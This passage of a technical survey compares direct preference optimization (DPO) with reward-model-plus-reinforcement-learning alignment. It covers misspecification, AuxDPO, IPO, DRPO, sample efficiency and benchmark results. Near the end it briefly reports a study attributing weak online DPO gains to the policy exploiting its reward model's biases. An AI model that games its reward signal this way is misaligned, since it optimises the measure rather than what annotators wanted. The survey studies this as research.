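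$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ weights each pair, as it does in reward-model training. Every pair starts with the same weight because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

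DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy if they use the same labels, $\beta$ and reference policy, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward differences, and if every optimisation reaches its optimum. The reference policy must also give every response a nonzero probability. The two methods agree even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, because both would still find the same best fit to the labels.

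Rafailov and colleagues prove that a policy that can take any form can represent every set of reward differences. A language model is more restricted because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the case where no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. DPO then selects the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it, just as fitting a misspecified reward model does.

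Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta},e^{-\theta},1)$. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. The gradient of the expected reward there is −1/3, so a small step towards negative $\theta$ favours the best response and raises the expected reward.

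Suppose annotators compare only responses 1 and 3, and $\beta=1$. The implicit rewards of these two differ by $\theta$ and their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets $\theta=1$. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected reward falls to about 1.85. Response 2 loses most of its probability although no annotator rejected it.

No method could learn the value of response 2 from those labels, so a fairer test includes a few comparisons involving response 2. The table shows the results with unlimited labels and $\beta=1$.

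| Method and comparisons | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 1–3 only | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, 98% 1–3 and 1% each of the other pairs | 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, 2–3 only | −2.00 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Two-stage method with the correct reward | −1.00 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

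With the 98% mix, a reward model with a separate score for each response would still recover all three rewards, and reinforcement learning would then reach the policy in the last row. DPO instead makes the policy worse than it was before training. Rare responses are not the cause, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

*AuxDPO*, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response:

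$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\phi(x,y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The condition on the right allows only offsets that leave the policy gradient at the reference policy unchanged. These offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset, while the offset of response 3 is free. Any mix of comparisons that links all three responses now gives $\theta=-0.5$, which is in the right direction but only half the distance to the two-stage optimum, because the method relies on an approximation that becomes accurate for large $\beta$.

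When a model has billions of parameters and the data contain far fewer responses, usually only offsets of zero will satisfy the condition exactly. The practical version, which the proof does not cover, therefore replaces the condition with a penalty applied batch by batch and keeps the offsets away from zero.

The measured gains are still large. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro's exam-style questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO reached 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, as expected if the policy's limited flexibility causes the problem. However, on one MMLU-Pro test with a 1-billion-parameter model, an older alternative called IPO gained more than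 AuxDPO. The main comparisons include no two-stage model, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it.

### Near-certain preferences

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses a failure of DPO that occurs even when the policy can take any form. If every annotator prefers A to B, the estimated reward difference between them is infinite, both in DPO and in a separate reward model. DPO therefore pushes the probability of B towards zero for any value of $\beta$. In the two-stage method, stopping the reward model's training early keeps the difference finite, and $\beta$ then limits how far the policy moves.

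IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In the form given by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=(\Delta-1)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference in implicit reward. Once $\Delta$ exceeds 1, the loss rises and pulls the policy back. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest at $\Delta=2p-1$, whereas for DPO it is lowest at $\Delta=\log(p/(1-p))$. With a 50:50 reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the policy answers A this often:

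| Annotators who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 87.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 88.1% |

This works well when each pair has only one label, since a single vote always looks unanimous. It works less well for safety or factual accuracy, because 12% of the time the policy in the example would still give an answer that everyone rejected. A smaller $\beta$ would lower that figure but also exaggerate small majorities.

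### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. Suppose a policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.4 and everything else 0.2. Training could change these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Both changes triple the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, so the loss is the same. In the second case, most of the probability goes to text that no annotator has judged.

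In a language model, the preferred and rejected responses share parameters and often much of their wording, so a gradient step that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. If each response had its own adjustable score, a step on one pair would always raise the probability of the preferred response. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the preferred response losing probability in individual gradient steps. In their own, more extreme example, the best response loses probability at the exact optimum while a worse one gains it.

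*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to turn requests about sound into settings in a fixed format. DPO's output became unreliable at low $\beta$, while GRPO produced valid output every time, even with no KL penalty. GRPO sampled its own responses and also received a reward of −1 for any that were badly formatted. The result therefore shows the value of penalising errors as they appear, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss function.

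The probability of a preferred response can fall even when training is working correctly. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, annotators prefer B to A, but the correct optimum lowers the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.16 at $\beta=0.5$ because C is better than both. A developer who sees preferred responses become less likely therefore needs to sample from the policy to find out what has replaced them.

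### Doubly robust estimation

DPO measures every change against the reference policy. For public datasets, the model that wrote the responses may be unknown or a mixture of several models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute reference policy to the preferred responses. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents DRPO, a method that tolerates an error in either the reference policy or the preference model if the other is correct.

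DRPO estimates how often annotators would prefer a response from the policy $\pi$ to one from the reference policy. Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be a model's prediction of the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $z$ be 1 if the annotator chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Each record contributes

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_j)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big).$$

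The first term uses only the preference model. The second corrects the first using the model's errors on real labels, reweighted to represent the responses that $\pi$ would give.

For example, suppose the reference policy answers A or B equally often, annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, and $\pi$ always answers A. The true win rate of $\pi$ against the reference policy is 0.60, counting a comparison of A with itself as a half. A preference model that wrongly predicts 50:50 gives an estimate of 0.50 on its own. Reweighting the labels without a preference model gives 0.75 if the developer believes that the reference policy answers A 40% of the time. DRPO gives exactly 0.60 when either the preference model or the assumed reference policy is correct, and 0.625 when both have these errors. Its error of 0.025 is the product of the preference model's error, 0.10, and the 25% error in the weights.

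Xu and colleagues prove that the same product appears in a bound on DRPO's loss in reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Their bound for PPO contains the reward error itself, and the one for DPO contains the error in the reference policy. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRPO always does better. The weights can become very large for whole responses, so the practical version caps them, which reintroduces some bias. DRPO also requires a preference model and fresh samples from the policy, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity.

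With GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat those of seven DPO variants, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. In dialogue, the Bradley–Terry version of DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO but did about as well as DPO. The gains were larger on summarisation, where the reference policy was known to be inaccurate, as the theory would suggest.

### What a separate reward model adds

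*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches under unlimited data and exact optimisation, measuring performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot express the optimum | Two-stage method at least as good | Either can be better |

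A separate reward model helps in the lower left case because reinforcement learning can find the best available policy for a correct reward. DPO does not always match that policy, even when it collects new pairs during training with PILAF's sampling scheme. In the upper right case, the reward model loses information that the policy could have used. If the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can represent the same reward differences, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO with new pairs from the current policy can outperform them.

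Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely than reward models to be too limited. A reward model scores finished text, but a policy generates one token at a time, so the probability it assigns to the first token has to reflect the rewards of all possible continuations.

This also affects how many labels each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two tokens and $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the first token's reward. With $n$ labels, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. They cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. With 4,096 features, and ignoring the unknown constants, exploiting that sparsity would reduce the error by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9.

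The theorem gives only limited support for ordinary reward models. The estimator with the faster rate must search over which features matter, which is impractical at this size. The same paper offers a practical estimator, but its upper bound on error shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$. DPO's lower bound applies once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, about 17 million labels here, and at that size the practical estimator's upper bound is worse than DPO's. Standard reward training uses neither estimator. When the response is a single choice and the reward and policy models are linear in the same features, Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of labels the two methods need.

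Their experiments are more persuasive on this point. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 labels, once as a reward model and once with DPO. When labels were scarce, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did. In separate tests, the two-stage method did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers.

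### Coverage and computing cost

Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Song and colleagues that DPO needs preference data covering the responses of every policy it might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs data covering the best policy's responses. Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises when the policy shifts probability to unfamiliar text. DPO computes its loss only on the stored pairs. A hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy.

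Raheja and Pochhi also say that online methods find good responses that the data did not cover. The methods can do this only if the reward model scores those responses correctly.

The practical argument for DPO is that it requires less computation than PPO. It needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference policy, and it trains on fixed text, much like supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues list the computation required for repeated sampling among PPO's main limitations. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says that DPO's training signal contains no sampling noise and that its loss can use responses from any model. It also notes that no theorem guarantees that lowering the DPO loss will raise the expected reward, and the three-response example shows how one can happen without the other.

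### Head-to-head results

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well at summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in the sentiment experiment was fairly weak, which favours DPO. They list later studies with better reward models in which the two-stage method outperformed DPO.

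*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the starting point. It reports results for a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, starting either from their public instruction-tuned versions or from those versions after further supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that each trained model won against the original instruction-tuned model.

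| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Optimising a reward directly | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then optimising a reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |

Without the extra fine-tuning, optimising a reward was clearly better than DPO for both models. With it, DPO was ahead for Qwen and far behind for Gemma. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of Qwen's 82.0%, whose 95% interval, 78.9 to 84.7, just includes the 79.0% reached without DPO. The methods were not compared directly with each other, and ties were common, making up 507 of the 800 comparisons for Gemma with DPO alone.

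A larger controlled study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), tested 20 DPO variants under identical conditions. SGRPO, a relative of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, but the rankings changed with model size. Changing the DPO loss often has a smaller effect. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), a modified loss raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 24.60% to 25.15%, although the gain on the harder Arena-Hard prompts was 3.7 points.

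Some of the advantage of newer methods may come from the reward model rather than from reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on why repeated rounds of DPO usually beat a single round on fixed data, and found that a key factor was the explicit preference model that labels the new pairs. Zhang therefore trains such a model first, then trains the policy on fixed data using the model's predicted probabilities instead of hard labels. This method still has two estimation stages but uses no reinforcement learning.

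Using a live reward model can also make results worse. In *CroCo*'s test, DPO on fixed pairs improved the model by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases as training went on. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is small. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods without DPO's known defects might still match online ones in some settings.

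Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests a test that a developer can run before reinforcement learning. The developer can train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same labels, then compare how well the reward model and the DPO policy's implicit reward predict held-out choices. The held-out pairs should include responses from the trained policy, since a reward model that is better only on the original pairs may lose its advantage once training changes the policy's responses. If the reward model predicts no better on these pairs, the developer can use DPO and save the compute that reinforcement learning would take.
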